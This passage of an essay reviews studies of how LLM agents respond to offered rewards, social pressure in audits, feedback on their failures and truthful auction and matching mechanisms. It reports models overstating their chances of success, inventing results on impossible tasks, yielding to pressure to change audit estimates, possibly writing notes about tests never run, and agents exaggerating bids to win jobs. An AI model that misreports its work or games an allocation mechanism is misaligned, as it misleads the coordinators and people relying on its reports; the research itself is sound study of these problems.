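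The offer had a much larger effect on which task a model chose. When Nahum and colleagues attached the $1,000 to one of two tasks, the models picked that task 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when there was no offer. In a shared task system, a stated reward might therefore make agents more likely to choose a job without making them do it any better.

Even the choice may not show that the models valued the money. When a task carried a threat of punishment, they also picked it more often than chance, 62 per cent of the time. If the punishment was for a failed attempt, an agent that cared about the payoff should have avoided that task. Perhaps any remark about one of the two options draws a model towards it. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, found a similar effect in a game where players chose between baskets of prizes. Labelling one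 basket as the default or suggesting it swayed older models much more than it swayed people.

### A career inducement in an audit

A model can also learn something about a person from the incentive they offer in a prompt. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) had nine current models do preliminary work for a senior associate at an audit firm. Each model read a case file and estimated an account balance, such as the reserve for unpaid debts. Then either the engagement partner (the associate's superior) or the client's chief financial officer called the estimate too high or too low, without giving new evidence.

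In some of these messages, the partner mentioned the coming promotion round, or the financial officer mentioned a job opening at the client, and said the associate would have a good chance if the audit went well. For comparison, other messages added a neutral sentence of similar length about a meeting room or an office move. Wang counted a model as yielding if it moved its estimate in the requested direction by more than $110,000, a tenth of the amount in dispute.

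Models yielded in 194 of 1,484 trials with the neutral sentence and in 52 of 1,484 with the inducement. About 140 of the 194 came from two fairly small open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, so the drop mostly reflects those two. The stronger commercial models seldom yielded even with the neutral sentence.

Most of the models referred the matter to someone more senior when the client hinted at a job. This happened in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 for the neutral sentence. The models differed more when the partner hinted at promotion. The three GPT-6 models referred the matter in 72 per cent of those trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. Wang points out that the accountants' ethics code treats a job offer from a client as an inducement, but leaves a superior's hint of promotion largely to the accountant's judgment.

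The inducement was offered to the human associate, so this experiment can't show how a model responds to a reward for itself. It does show that the models didn't simply pursue whatever benefited the person they worked for. A job offer from the client seems to have worked mainly as a warning sign. The partner's sentence is harder to interpret, because it promised a good chance of promotion "if you do well on this audit job". Doing well could mean defending a correct estimate, which would then also be the best way to earn the promotion.

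### Payoffs as information about the task

Most of these results fit the idea that a model responds to what the prompt indicates about the task, and that a payoff matters when it changes which response is correct. The penalty for overstatement in Zaman and colleagues' bargaining game changed the best move, whereas a prize for the winning essay doesn't change what makes an essay good. The same idea would explain why stated payoffs can shift the confidence that models report. It also explains why calling a model "world-class" improved its writing although the phrase offered no reward.

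The idea can explain almost any result after the fact. When a threat lowers exam scores, one can say that it signalled a distraction, but if it had raised them, one could have said that it signalled importance. A $1,000 tip presumably signals importance too, yet it did not have the same effect as Zhou and Ackerman's appeal. Their appeal also combined an instruction to perform well with talk of the stakes, so it is not clear which part caused the effect. Varying the two separately would help to settle this.

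The models may not have believed the promises, and none of these experiments rules that out. The experiments described rewards without delivering any, and a model has good reason to doubt that a stranger will tip it a trillion dollars. An agent that wanted the money but didn't believe the promise would behave just like one that didn't want it. The harmful-cause result counts somewhat against disbelief as the explanation, since the models evidently didn't dismiss everything about the sponsor as fiction. A proper test would use a principal that had paid the agent before and could show it. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports only the fairly narrow claim that unbacked promises and threats don't reliably improve a model's work.

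Appeals for effort have limits as well. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, the appeal lengthened the essays by 17 words on average and the postmortems by 66, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. Length didn't explain the whole effect, because the postmortems also proposed more concrete actions after an adjustment for word count. But in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), a line in capitals telling a model to think carefully shifted accuracy by at most about a point when the model sorted tweets and complaints into categories. An appeal may help mainly where the model has room to write more or polish its text.

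The coordinator wants the agent fixing the refund software to run the tests even when nobody can check. None of these experiments measured whether an offer or an appeal makes a model less likely to skip steps in that situation. An appeal might produce a longer and more convincing note about tests that the agent never ran. Naming the tests and asking for their logs would be a better use of the prompt, because it tells the agent what careful work involves and gives the coordinator something to inspect.

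## Showing agents their failures before they accept a task

An agent that does no better work when offered $1,000 might still use its own record. If the coordinator shows the agent its recent failures, the agent could lower its estimate of its chances of success and turn down tasks it would probably fail.

Whether declining helps depends on how accurately the agent estimates its chance of success. Suppose a job carries a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 1 for failure, so it is worth taking only if the chance of success is above 0.5. If agent A believes its chance is 0.7, it expects to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and takes the job. But if its real chance is 0.4, it loses 0.2 on average (0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2).

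A large enough penalty would make A decline this job. With a penalty of *L*, a job is worth taking only if the chance of completing it is above *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). At a penalty of 2 the threshold is 67 per cent, so A still accepts, and it now loses 0.8 on average. At a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75 per cent, and A correctly declines. But if A estimates a 70 per cent chance for every job, it also declines the ones it would almost certainly complete. To choose well, A needs discrimination, meaning that its estimates are higher for jobs it will complete than for jobs it will fail.

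### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave models decisions of this kind. They first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 Python problems, before attempting any. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most had some ability to tell the problems they would solve from those they would not.

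Each model then received nine contract offers, one at a time, each paying $1 for working code and charging $1 for code that failed. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. Everything stayed in the conversation, so the model could read all its earlier decisions and results at each new contract.

The models could solve half of the problems on offer, so taking every contract earned nothing on average, the same as taking none. Perfect judgment would have earned 50 cents per contract. Across 512 such sequences, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far too many contracts at first but only about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and kept earning roughly nothing. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude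 Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

The models that improved did so mainly by becoming more cautious. Their discrimination rose only slightly, and every model still predicted a success rate above 50 per cent at the ninth contract. Caution pays if a model already has some discrimination. For example, suppose a model that accepts every contract makes an average profit of zero. If it instead accepts 70 per cent of the solvable problems and 30 per cent of the others, its average profit rises to 20 cents per contract. Declining at random would leave the average at zero.

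Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down contracts, but its stated chance of success did not fall much. The feedback would therefore help a coordinator that lets the agent decide whether to accept a task, but it would help much less if the coordinator made that decision from the agent's stated confidence.

Along with the feedback, the models had standing instructions to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. They had these instructions from the first contract, so the instructions alone can't easily explain a change between the first and the ninth. But the experiment doesn't show that the feedback would have had the same effect without the instructions.

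*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. This benchmark gave 16 models tasks with two parts from different subjects and counted how often a model went ahead unaided in a subject it was weak in and got the answer wrong. This happened 60.0 per cent of the time when models had no information about themselves, 60.5 per cent when they saw their own scores, and 51.4 per cent when they were also told how to use the scores. That suggests the instruction matters a good deal, but the support is weak because the benchmark is one person's work and its figures don't always agree (the highest failure rate is 93.7 per cent in the text and 100 in a table).

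A model that declined a contract got no feedback on whether it would have succeeded. A few early failures could therefore make it too cautious, and while it kept declining, it would get no results to correct its caution. This may not matter much over nine contracts, but in a permanent task market the coordinator might have to give cautious agents an occasional trial job.

### Knowing oneself or knowing what is hard

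Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from problems that all of the original models had solved and problems that all of them had failed. A model could therefore earn the full 50 cents by recognising which problems are hard for language models in general, without knowing anything specific about its own abilities.

Other evidence suggests that much apparent self-knowledge is of this general kind. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that frontier models are better than smaller ones at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying which tendencies are their own. The frontier models' predictions fitted smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes a quiz with the same payoffs as the contracts, in which models could pass on a question. Their decisions to pass followed the question's general difficulty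 more closely than their decisions to hand it to a teammate in another version of the quiz.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks. On one task, the large model GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both gave an estimate of 88 per cent. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

An agent that knows only how hard a job is in general can still warn a coordinator that the job is risky. This doesn't help the coordinator choose between agents A and C, though, because both would give roughly the same estimate.

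### Whether agents act on their own estimates

*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), distinguishes monitoring, which is judging one's own performance, from control, which is acting on that judgment. An agent could judge its own performance accurately and still accept tasks it should decline.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that control was fine, and that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates. For each level of earnings so far, they looked for a cut-off in the model's estimates above which it accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. This is decent evidence of consistency, although each model wrote its estimate and its decision in the same line, which may have made the two more likely to match.

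Their second test is weak because it could hardly have failed. It checked whether each model valued more money above less, as a rational agent should, and every model did. But they calculated these values from the cut-offs, using a formula that makes each extra dollar worth (1 − *c*) ÷ *c* times the previous one, where *c* is the cut-off. That ratio is positive for any cut-off between 0 and 1.

Barkan and colleagues interpret the cut-offs, which were above 50 per cent, as risk aversion, but the models seem more likely to have been following the instruction to decline unless confident, or discounting estimates that had proved too high, which would be sensible. If risk aversion were the explanation, a model with a cut-off of 75 per cent would value each further dollar at a third of the one before, so after it had won five dollars, a sixth would be worth almost nothing to it.

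All of the contracts had the same $1 penalty, so they can't show whether the cut-off moves when the penalty changes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. The confidence needed to justify answering then ranges from 9 to 99 per cent. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67 per cent at penalties of 10 and above, where answering is justified only at a confidence of at least 91 per cent. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

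The two results are compatible. The contract models were strongly encouraged to decline and could see their own failures, while Wang and colleagues mostly just stated the penalty. A model may keep to a cut-off without working out where it should be.

A coordinator can do that arithmetic itself. When Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to GPT-5-mini's stated confidence, its average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models in this test improved, but their stated confidence was so inflated that they still scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question.

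Taking the decision away from the model also worked in the *MIRROR* benchmark, where a program sent tasks in a model's weak subjects to an outside helper. Confident failures fell to 14.3 per cent, partly because tasks sent to the helper no longer counted as failures. A fairer measure is the share of tasks the whole system got right, which rose from 37.3 to 47.5 per cent when the helper was correct about half the time.

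Some tasks are impossible for any agent, so an agent can decline them without knowing how skilled it is. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, gave 64 such tasks to an agent running on GPT-5.5. One was to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of the tasks, but it also stopped, gave the correct reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26.

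Chen and colleagues then searched for better prompts and control software around the same model. When they selected only for correct refusals, the share of impossible tasks handled properly rose from 45 to 94 per cent on the tasks used in the search. On new tasks from a retail setting, a set-up selected the same way handled 8 of 32 impossible tasks properly, no more than before, and completed 9 of 32 feasible tasks, down from 19. A set-up selected for both refusals and completed work still completed 19 feasible tasks. These are single runs, but the drop in completed tasks makes sense, since an agent that earns credit only for declining can score well by declining too often.

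### Confidence during a long job

An agent working on a long job also gets feedback from error messages and test results. Barkan and colleagues had ten models try to fix faults in real software, with up to 70 tool calls per task, and asked them to re-estimate their chance of success after each call. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first made their estimates better at separating successes from failures, but it then rose gradually on the failures too. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

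*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on 100 harder software tasks with newer models. A second copy of the model estimated the chance of success, first from the record of the unfinished work and later from the finished patch. The table gives the average estimates in per cent.

| Model | A quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done | Finished patch | Actual success |
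|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 27 |

Here confidence fell during the work, whereas the Sonnet models' confidence had risen. This may be because the second copy was reading another agent's unfinished work, with a prompt that suggested looking for signs of confusion. The drop was mostly useless for predicting failure, because confidence fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it solved. A coordinator that stopped jobs when confidence dropped would be about as likely to cancel a successful attempt as a failing one.

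Seeing a finished patch made the models more confident, whether or not the patch worked. In one case the model put the chance of success at 45 per cent before any work began, correctly naming the main risk, and at 82 per cent after seeing a plausible patch that turned out to be broken. Asking the reviewer to find bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the estimates for working and broken patches by almost the same amount, so the coordinator could have done as well by subtracting a fixed amount from each estimate afterwards. The other two models lowered their estimates more for broken patches, but with 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

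### Newer models

The models in the contract experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Barkan and colleagues turned off the models' hidden reasoning so that they couldn't solve a problem before predicting the result. Overconfidence before any feedback fell steadily as Claude models became more capable, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

Later evidence is also mixed. *AgentTime* (2026) compared the scores that coding agents gave their own finished programs with the results of hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 percentage points on average, and rated failed programs highly too. Of two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol still consistently overestimated its scores, while Opus 5 usually underestimated its own, typically by more than 10 points, which would lead it to decline some work it could do. On one very large program, both newer models recognised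 that the job had gone badly but still estimated their scores at about 70 per cent, when the real scores were 7 and 14.5 per cent.

Larger models seem to overestimate themselves less. In the command-line tests by Suvarna and colleagues, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 points, while two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. All three lowered their predictions on the harder of the two sets of tasks, but by less than their success fell. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that stated confidence stays high as tasks get harder. These results don't show how a current model would respond to a run of failed contracts. Testing that would require repeating the experiment with longer tasks and reasoning switched on.

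### Keeping the lesson for the next job

Sonnet 3.5 became more selective with its earlier results in its context, the text it was working from, but the model itself did not change. Each of the 512 sequences began without those results, so an agent that learned caution in one conversation would start the next as overconfident as before.

Developers can make the effect of this feedback last by training the model. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for confidence that matched the eventual outcome and cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The coordinator can also keep the record itself, as in the task market. A third option is to give the agent a written memory. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which software writes a note after each task, sometimes using the task's score,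 and later adds relevant notes to the agent's context.

Notes about past failures can improve an agent's work. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tested a GPT-5.5 agent on four sequences of 200 tasks. The agent was better at finding and selecting the tools it needed when it had notes about failures than when it had notes about successes. Notes about successes led to more precise tool use and fewer steps. Keeping both kinds of notes gave the agent most of these benefits. But finding the right tool is a different skill from knowing when to decline a task.

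*Hippo* (2026) reports that when an agent simply accumulated lessons, its performance rose at first but then fell below that of an agent with no memory, because it kept retrieving misleading lessons.

Old notes can also do harm when conditions change. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents with out-of-date experience from an earlier task succeeded only 46 per cent of the time. When researchers instead gave them a hand-written history in which the agent checked its result, they succeeded 88 per cent of the time, largely because they copied the checking. Tests that use hand-written histories may therefore make memory look safer than it is.

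A record of failures could go out of date in the same way. If agent A's developer gives it a better model, notes about last month's broken patches may lead it to decline refund jobs that it could now complete. It would then produce no new results to show that the notes are wrong.

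## Auctions that pay agents to bid truthfully

An agent that has learned its real chance of success may still overstate it to win a job. In Qi and colleagues' task market, a false claim didn't hurt the agent until several jobs later, when its track record began to count against it. An auction can discourage false claims on each job by setting payments so that an honest bid earns the most.

The best-known design of this kind is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 10 to a bidder. Bidding 8 can't lower the price the bidder would pay, because the bid only determines whether they win. If the highest rival bid is 9, they lose an item they could have bought at a profit of 1. Bidding 12 would win the item against a highest rival bid of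 11, but at a loss of 1.

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea in the early 1970s to decisions that affect many participants. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, the organiser picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the loss it causes the others. This "pivot charge" is the total value the others could have had without the participant, minus the value they get with it. In a second-price auction, only the runner-up loses out because of the winner, so the winner pays the runner-up's bid.

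### Paying for the result instead of the claim

Suppose a working patch for the refund software is worth 10 to the coordinator. Agent A succeeds with probability 0.9 and spends 3 on computing. Agent B succeeds with probability 0.7 and spends 2. A's expected surplus is 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 and B's is 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5, so A should get the job.

The coordinator might ask each agent for its probability and cost, give the job to the agent with the higher score, and pay the winner 10 times its claimed probability minus the runner-up's score. If both are honest, A receives 9 − 5 = 4 and keeps 1 after its costs. If A instead claims certainty, it receives 5 and keeps 2 for the same work. B can also gain by exaggerating. If it claims certainty while A is honest, its score rises to 8, so it wins, receives 10 − 6 = 4 and keeps 2. If both agents claim certainty, their scores differ only in cost, and B gets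 the job.

The remedy is to replace the claimed value with the realised one:

payment = value of the result − surplus available without the winner

A now receives 10 − 5 = 5 if the patch works and 0 − 5 = −5 if it fails. That averages 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4, which leaves an expected profit of 1. A gains nothing by claiming certainty, because its payment no longer depends on its own claim. B can still win by claiming 0.9, which gives it a score of 7, but it receives 4 on success and −6 on failure. That averages 1, which is 1 less than its cost of 2. In general, the winner's expected profit is its own true surplus minus the runner-up's score, and an honest bid wins exactly when that difference is positive.

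The coordinator ends up with 5 whether or not the patch works. If the patch works, the coordinator gets something worth 10 and pays the agent 5. If it fails, the agent owes the coordinator 5. The agent therefore bears all the risk, which is possible only if somebody can pay the 5. An LLM agent has no money, so its operator would have to pay. If the "payment" is only a number in a prompt, the coordinator bears the loss when the patch fails.

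Without competition from B, A's expected profit would rise from 1 to 6, so an owner who ran both agents would earn more by keeping B out of the auction.

Like a proper scoring rule, this payment rule doesn't correct an honest mistake. If B believes that its chance is 0.9, it keeps winning jobs and losing an average of 1 on each, unless its operator notices the losses and adjusts its bids.

### An auction among model providers

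*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses this payment rule to decide which language model answers a query. Each model's provider bids by reporting a probability and a cost. The buyer picks the bid with the highest score if that score is above zero, and payment follows once an automatic evaluator has accepted or rejected the answer. Each provider keeps a reserve to cover negative payments. The rule goes back to a 2008 design by Ryan Porter and colleagues for tasks that may fail. That design assumed everyone could see whether a task had succeeded, while Chen and colleagues allow the evaluator to be wrong.

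They prove that no other score earns a provider more than its honest one, whatever the rivals bid. The provider gets credit when the evaluator accepts its answer, so its honest score is based on the chance of acceptance, which may differ from the chance that the answer is right. Suppose B writes convincing patches that the evaluator accepts 95 per cent of the time, although only 70 per cent work. B's honest score is then 9.5 − 2 = 7.5, which beats A's 6. B receives 9.5 − 6 = 3.5 on average for patches worth 7. Although nobody has lied, the coordinator keeps only 3.5, when it would have kept 5 if A had won.

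The guarantee also covers only the score, not the probability and cost used to calculate it. A gets the same result from reporting a probability of 0.9 and a cost of 3 as from reporting certainty and a cost of 4. The coordinator therefore can't safely reuse the reported probability, for instance to decide which patches a person should check. To do so, it would have to combine the pivot charge with a proper scoring rule for the reported probability.

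A further assumption is that a provider wouldn't change its estimate if it saw the rival bids. This is doubtful for language models, whose confidence often reflects how hard a task is in general, so a rival's low bid could be a sign that the job is harder than it looks. Chen and colleagues show that the gain from misreporting is still limited in this case. If rival bids could shift a provider's estimate by at most 0.05, misreporting gains it at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on the refund job, which is half of A's expected profit.

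They also put a ceiling on the surplus lost through mistakes by the evaluator and the providers:

loss ≤ 2 × value × *L* × (evaluator error + prediction error)

The formula measures errors on the scale that a curve converts into probabilities, and *L* is the steepest slope of that curve. For the logistic curve, a common choice, *L* is ¼. If both errors are 0.5, each enough to raise a 70 per cent chance to 79 per cent, the ceiling for a job worth 10 is 5. No one could gain more than 6 from this job, so the ceiling rules out very little. Actual losses would usually be much smaller.

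The main tests used recorded answers from eleven older models on six benchmarks. For each model, a small neural network used the text of a query to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and this prediction became the model's bid. Averaged over a range of budgets, the auction's answers were better than those of five centralised routers on every benchmark, although its lead over the best of them ranged from 0.03 to 3 percentage points. These results support giving each model its own predictor. They do not test the payments, because the networks always bid what they had computed, so the same rule for choosing winners would have picked the same models without any payments.

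### A matching based on predicted quality

*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that predicts each agent's quality, speed and cost from earlier jobs instead of asking agents how good they are. The bidders are the clients, who report how much they value having a request served. Agents can handle only a few requests at once, so the platform matches requests to agents in the way that gives the highest total value after costs.

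A client pays the agent's cost plus a pivot charge. Suppose an agent has one free slot and serving a request costs 3. One client values the service at 10 and another at 7. The first client gets the slot and pays 7, which covers the cost of 3 and a pivot charge of 4, the surplus the second client would have had.

The abstract claims "truthful capability reporting", but the theorem covers only the clients and assumes that agents report their costs honestly. Agents can't exaggerate their ability in this system because they don't report it. This may well be more practical for a coordinator with a long record of results. However, the system doesn't use what agents know about themselves, and a new agent needs some trial jobs before the platform can predict its results.

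Liu and colleagues tested truthfulness by comparing four scripted bidding strategies over 100 rounds: honest, always high, always low and random. The honest script earned the most, as the theory predicts. Small open models answered the requests, but the scripts chose the bids, so the test can't show whether a model would recognise that honest bidding earns more.

Much of the system's efficiency comes from reusing earlier processing rather than from truthful bidding. The platform tends to send a follow-up question to the agent that already has the conversation in its cache, so that agent doesn't have to process the text again. On one dialogue benchmark, the agents reused 80 per cent of the earlier work, compared with 53 per cent under the next-best router. Liu and colleagues report a cost saving of about 35 per cent over one router, but the saving over the cheapest alternative in their table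 was 27 per cent.

### Confidence bids corrected by calibration

In *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026), a planning model splits a problem into steps, and each candidate model rates its own confidence in each step from 0 to 1. The system lowers a model's rating if its ratings have been too high on similar tasks, subtracts a penalty for price and slowness, and assigns the step to the model with the highest score. The system makes no payments, and the paper contains no proofs about incentives.

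The table compares this auction, with and without the correction, with a strong single model. Figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (figures in papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
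| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

With raw confidence ratings, the auction did worse than the single model on four of the five benchmarks. This is expected, because an auction on stated confidence favours the most overconfident bidder. With corrected ratings, the auction did better than the single model on all five.

Some of the gains are weak evidence for the auction. AIME has only 30 problems, so the improvement there is about one problem. On MMLU-Pro, splitting the questions into steps raised the single model to 70.0 without any auction. The corrected auction reached 70.7, and the score of 71.9 appears to include a further adjustment that used the right answers as feedback. The SPIQA result is more convincing because the two models had different strengths. One was much better at finding the relevant figure and the other at reasoning from it, and the auction mostly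 gave the figure-finding steps to the first model.

The correction addresses honest overconfidence, which the payment rule does not. However, it would not stop an agent that wanted to be chosen from exaggerating. As long as a higher rating leads to a higher corrected score, such an agent does best by always claiming 1. The agent could also give modest ratings while the system collects its calibration data and exaggerate afterwards. The models in these tests had no reason to do either, since they were asked for a confidence rating and not told that a job depended on it.

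| Design | Who bids | What the proof covers | Source of the bids in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-aware auction (Chen and colleagues) | Model providers | Honest scores, given the provider's beliefs about the evaluator | Trained predictors and simulated sellers |
| IEMAS (Liu and colleagues) | Clients | Clients' honest valuations, if agents' costs are honest | Scripts |
| Agora (Zhou and colleagues) | Language models | No proof about incentives | Models' confidence ratings |

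### Preferences that change with the prompt

A more basic objection is that a language model may have no fixed values to report. It may prefer plan X to plan Y under one prompt and Y to X under another. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), presents a theorem that VCG fails for such agents. Guo claims that, whatever the payments, with two or more agents there is some assignment of prompts under which at least one agent would do better by reporting dishonestly.

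In the proof, an agent A prefers X under its current prompt but reports the values it would hold under a different prompt, where it prefers Y. Suppose A currently values X at 5 and Y at 3, and under the other prompt would value X at 2 and Y at 8. The other participants together value X at 4 and Y at 1. If A reports honestly, the auction picks X, with a total of 9 against 4 for Y. If A reports the other values, the auction picks Y, with a reported total of 9 against 6 for X.

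Without A, the others would choose X and get 4, which is the baseline for the pivot charge. If A is honest, they still get 4, so A pays nothing and keeps 5. If A misreports, they get only 1, so A pays 3 for a plan it currently values at 3, which leaves it with nothing and 5 worse off than if it had been honest.

Guo reaches the opposite conclusion because the payment formula in the proof has the opposite sign to the usual VCG charge. Under that formula, A receives 3 for harming the others, so it earns 6 by lying instead of 5. With the correct sign, A never gains by lying, whatever the numbers. Its gain from the lie equals the total current value of Y minus the total current value of X, and the auction picked X because its total was at least as high. The theorem is therefore false for ordinary VCG, as long as the agent's prompt stays the same throughout the auction.

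A weaker version of the objection still applies. An agent might bid after reading a short job description and then receive longer instructions that change what it prefers. Whoever writes the prompt can also choose the preferences the agent bids with. In Guo's example, a financial institution gives its compliance assistant a lenient reading of the rules for some questions and a strict one for others. VCG would elicit the assistant's values under each prompt, but those may not be the values that matter.

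One reply is that the relevant preferences belong to the agent's owner. The developer who enters A in the auction wants money, and rewriting A's prompt doesn't change that. If the new prompt makes A bid badly, the developer loses money and has a reason to change it back. On this view, the prompt is like a collector's instructions to someone bidding for her, and VCG's guarantee applies to the developer, as it would to the collector.

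This reply seems right for most task markets, where the relevant quantities are a cost and a chance of success. If a change of prompt moves A's stated chance from 0.9 to 0.7, at least one of those estimates is wrong, which is a problem of accuracy. The reply is weaker when the owner's wishes are hard to put into numbers. Ford and colleagues' results suggest that an agent left to infer its owner's values could bid inconsistently. If one company owns the coordinator and all the agents, the auction has no separate owners' interests to reconcile.

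Guo's measurements suggest that poor play is a bigger problem than preferences that reverse when the prompt changes. In game situations that required looking at most two steps ahead, GPT-4 deviated from the best move about 14 per cent of the time through poor play and 2 per cent of the time because a change of prompt reversed its preferences. The other three models, all old by now, showed a similar split.

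The thesis recommends "obviously strategy-proof" mechanisms, in which the worst result of acting honestly at any point is at least as good as the best result of deviating. An auction with a rising price is an example, because a bidder only has to decide whether to stay in at the current price. A sealed second-price auction also rewards honesty, but it's harder to see why. The recommendation doesn't depend on the theorem.

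### How models bid

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024, revised September 2026) ran standard laboratory auctions with five models in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. In each auction, three bidders running on the same model received values for an item and were told to maximise expected profit. The table shows how far bids were, on average, from the theoretically best bid, as a percentage of the average best bid. A dash means fewer than 30 usable bids.

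| Auction | People | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent values | 24.8 | 0.1 | 27.1 | 24.1 | 27.6 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 10.7 | 53.1 |
| Rising price, related values | 3.5 | – | – | 5.7 | 0.8 | – |

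In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so a bidder has to decide how far below its value to bid. With three bidders and these values, the best bid is two thirds of the value. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini came much closer to the best bid in second-price auctions, where it equals the value. They came closer still in auctions with a rising price, where there were enough bids to judge. Llama bid badly in all the auctions.

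GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before acting, was almost perfect in the sealed auctions. In the rising-price auctions, it stated the correct strategy at the start but never went through the individual steps, so it produced no usable bids. A task market would need software to turn such a statement into bids.

The wording of the instructions also affected how truthfully models bid. In one version of the second-price auction, Shah and colleagues described the sealed bid as the price at which the bidder would automatically drop out of a rising-price auction. GPT-4o and Claude bid more truthfully with this description, even though the rules were the same. Gemini, which was already close to truthful, did not improve.

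In these auctions each bidder is told its value, whereas an agent bidding for a repair job has to estimate its own chance of success. A closer comparison is the common-value auction, in which the item is worth the same to everyone but each bidder sees only a noisy estimate of that value. The bidder with the most inflated estimate tends to win and overpay, which is called the winner's curse. In this kind of auction, even GPT-5-mini missed the best bid by 30 per cent under first-price rules and 15 per cent under second-price rules, although each figure comes from only 30 bids. Bidding one's own estimate is not the best policy here, because winning is evidence that the estimate was too high. Chen and colleagues' assumption about rival bids excludes this case.

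### How models report preferences in matching

Matching mechanisms assign people to schools or jobs without payments. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash act for applicants. Five applicants competed for five places. Each agent knew everyone's preferences and submitted a ranking, which counted as truthful only if it exactly matched the preferences given for its applicant.

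| Rule | Honesty always best? | Truthful rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | about 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | about 87% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | mostly 70–90% for Gemini, higher for GPT-5.2 |

In random serial dictatorship, applicants take turns in a random order, and each gets the highest remaining place on its list. It's easy to see why a false list can't help. In deferred acceptance, applicants apply to places in the order they listed them, and each place provisionally keeps the best applicant so far. The adjusted version removes some applications that block other applicants without benefiting the one who applied, then runs the process again. Top trading cycles lets applicants exchange their priorities at different places in closed loops, and it's much harder to see why honesty is best.

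The models were more truthful than people. In a comparable experiment with human subjects, about 55 per cent were truthful under deferred acceptance and 70 per cent under the adjusted version. The models also misreported more when they could gain from it. The study included the older Boston mechanism, in which every acceptance is final, so an applicant can lose out by listing a popular place first. The agents were far less truthful under this mechanism, and those that misreported got better places.

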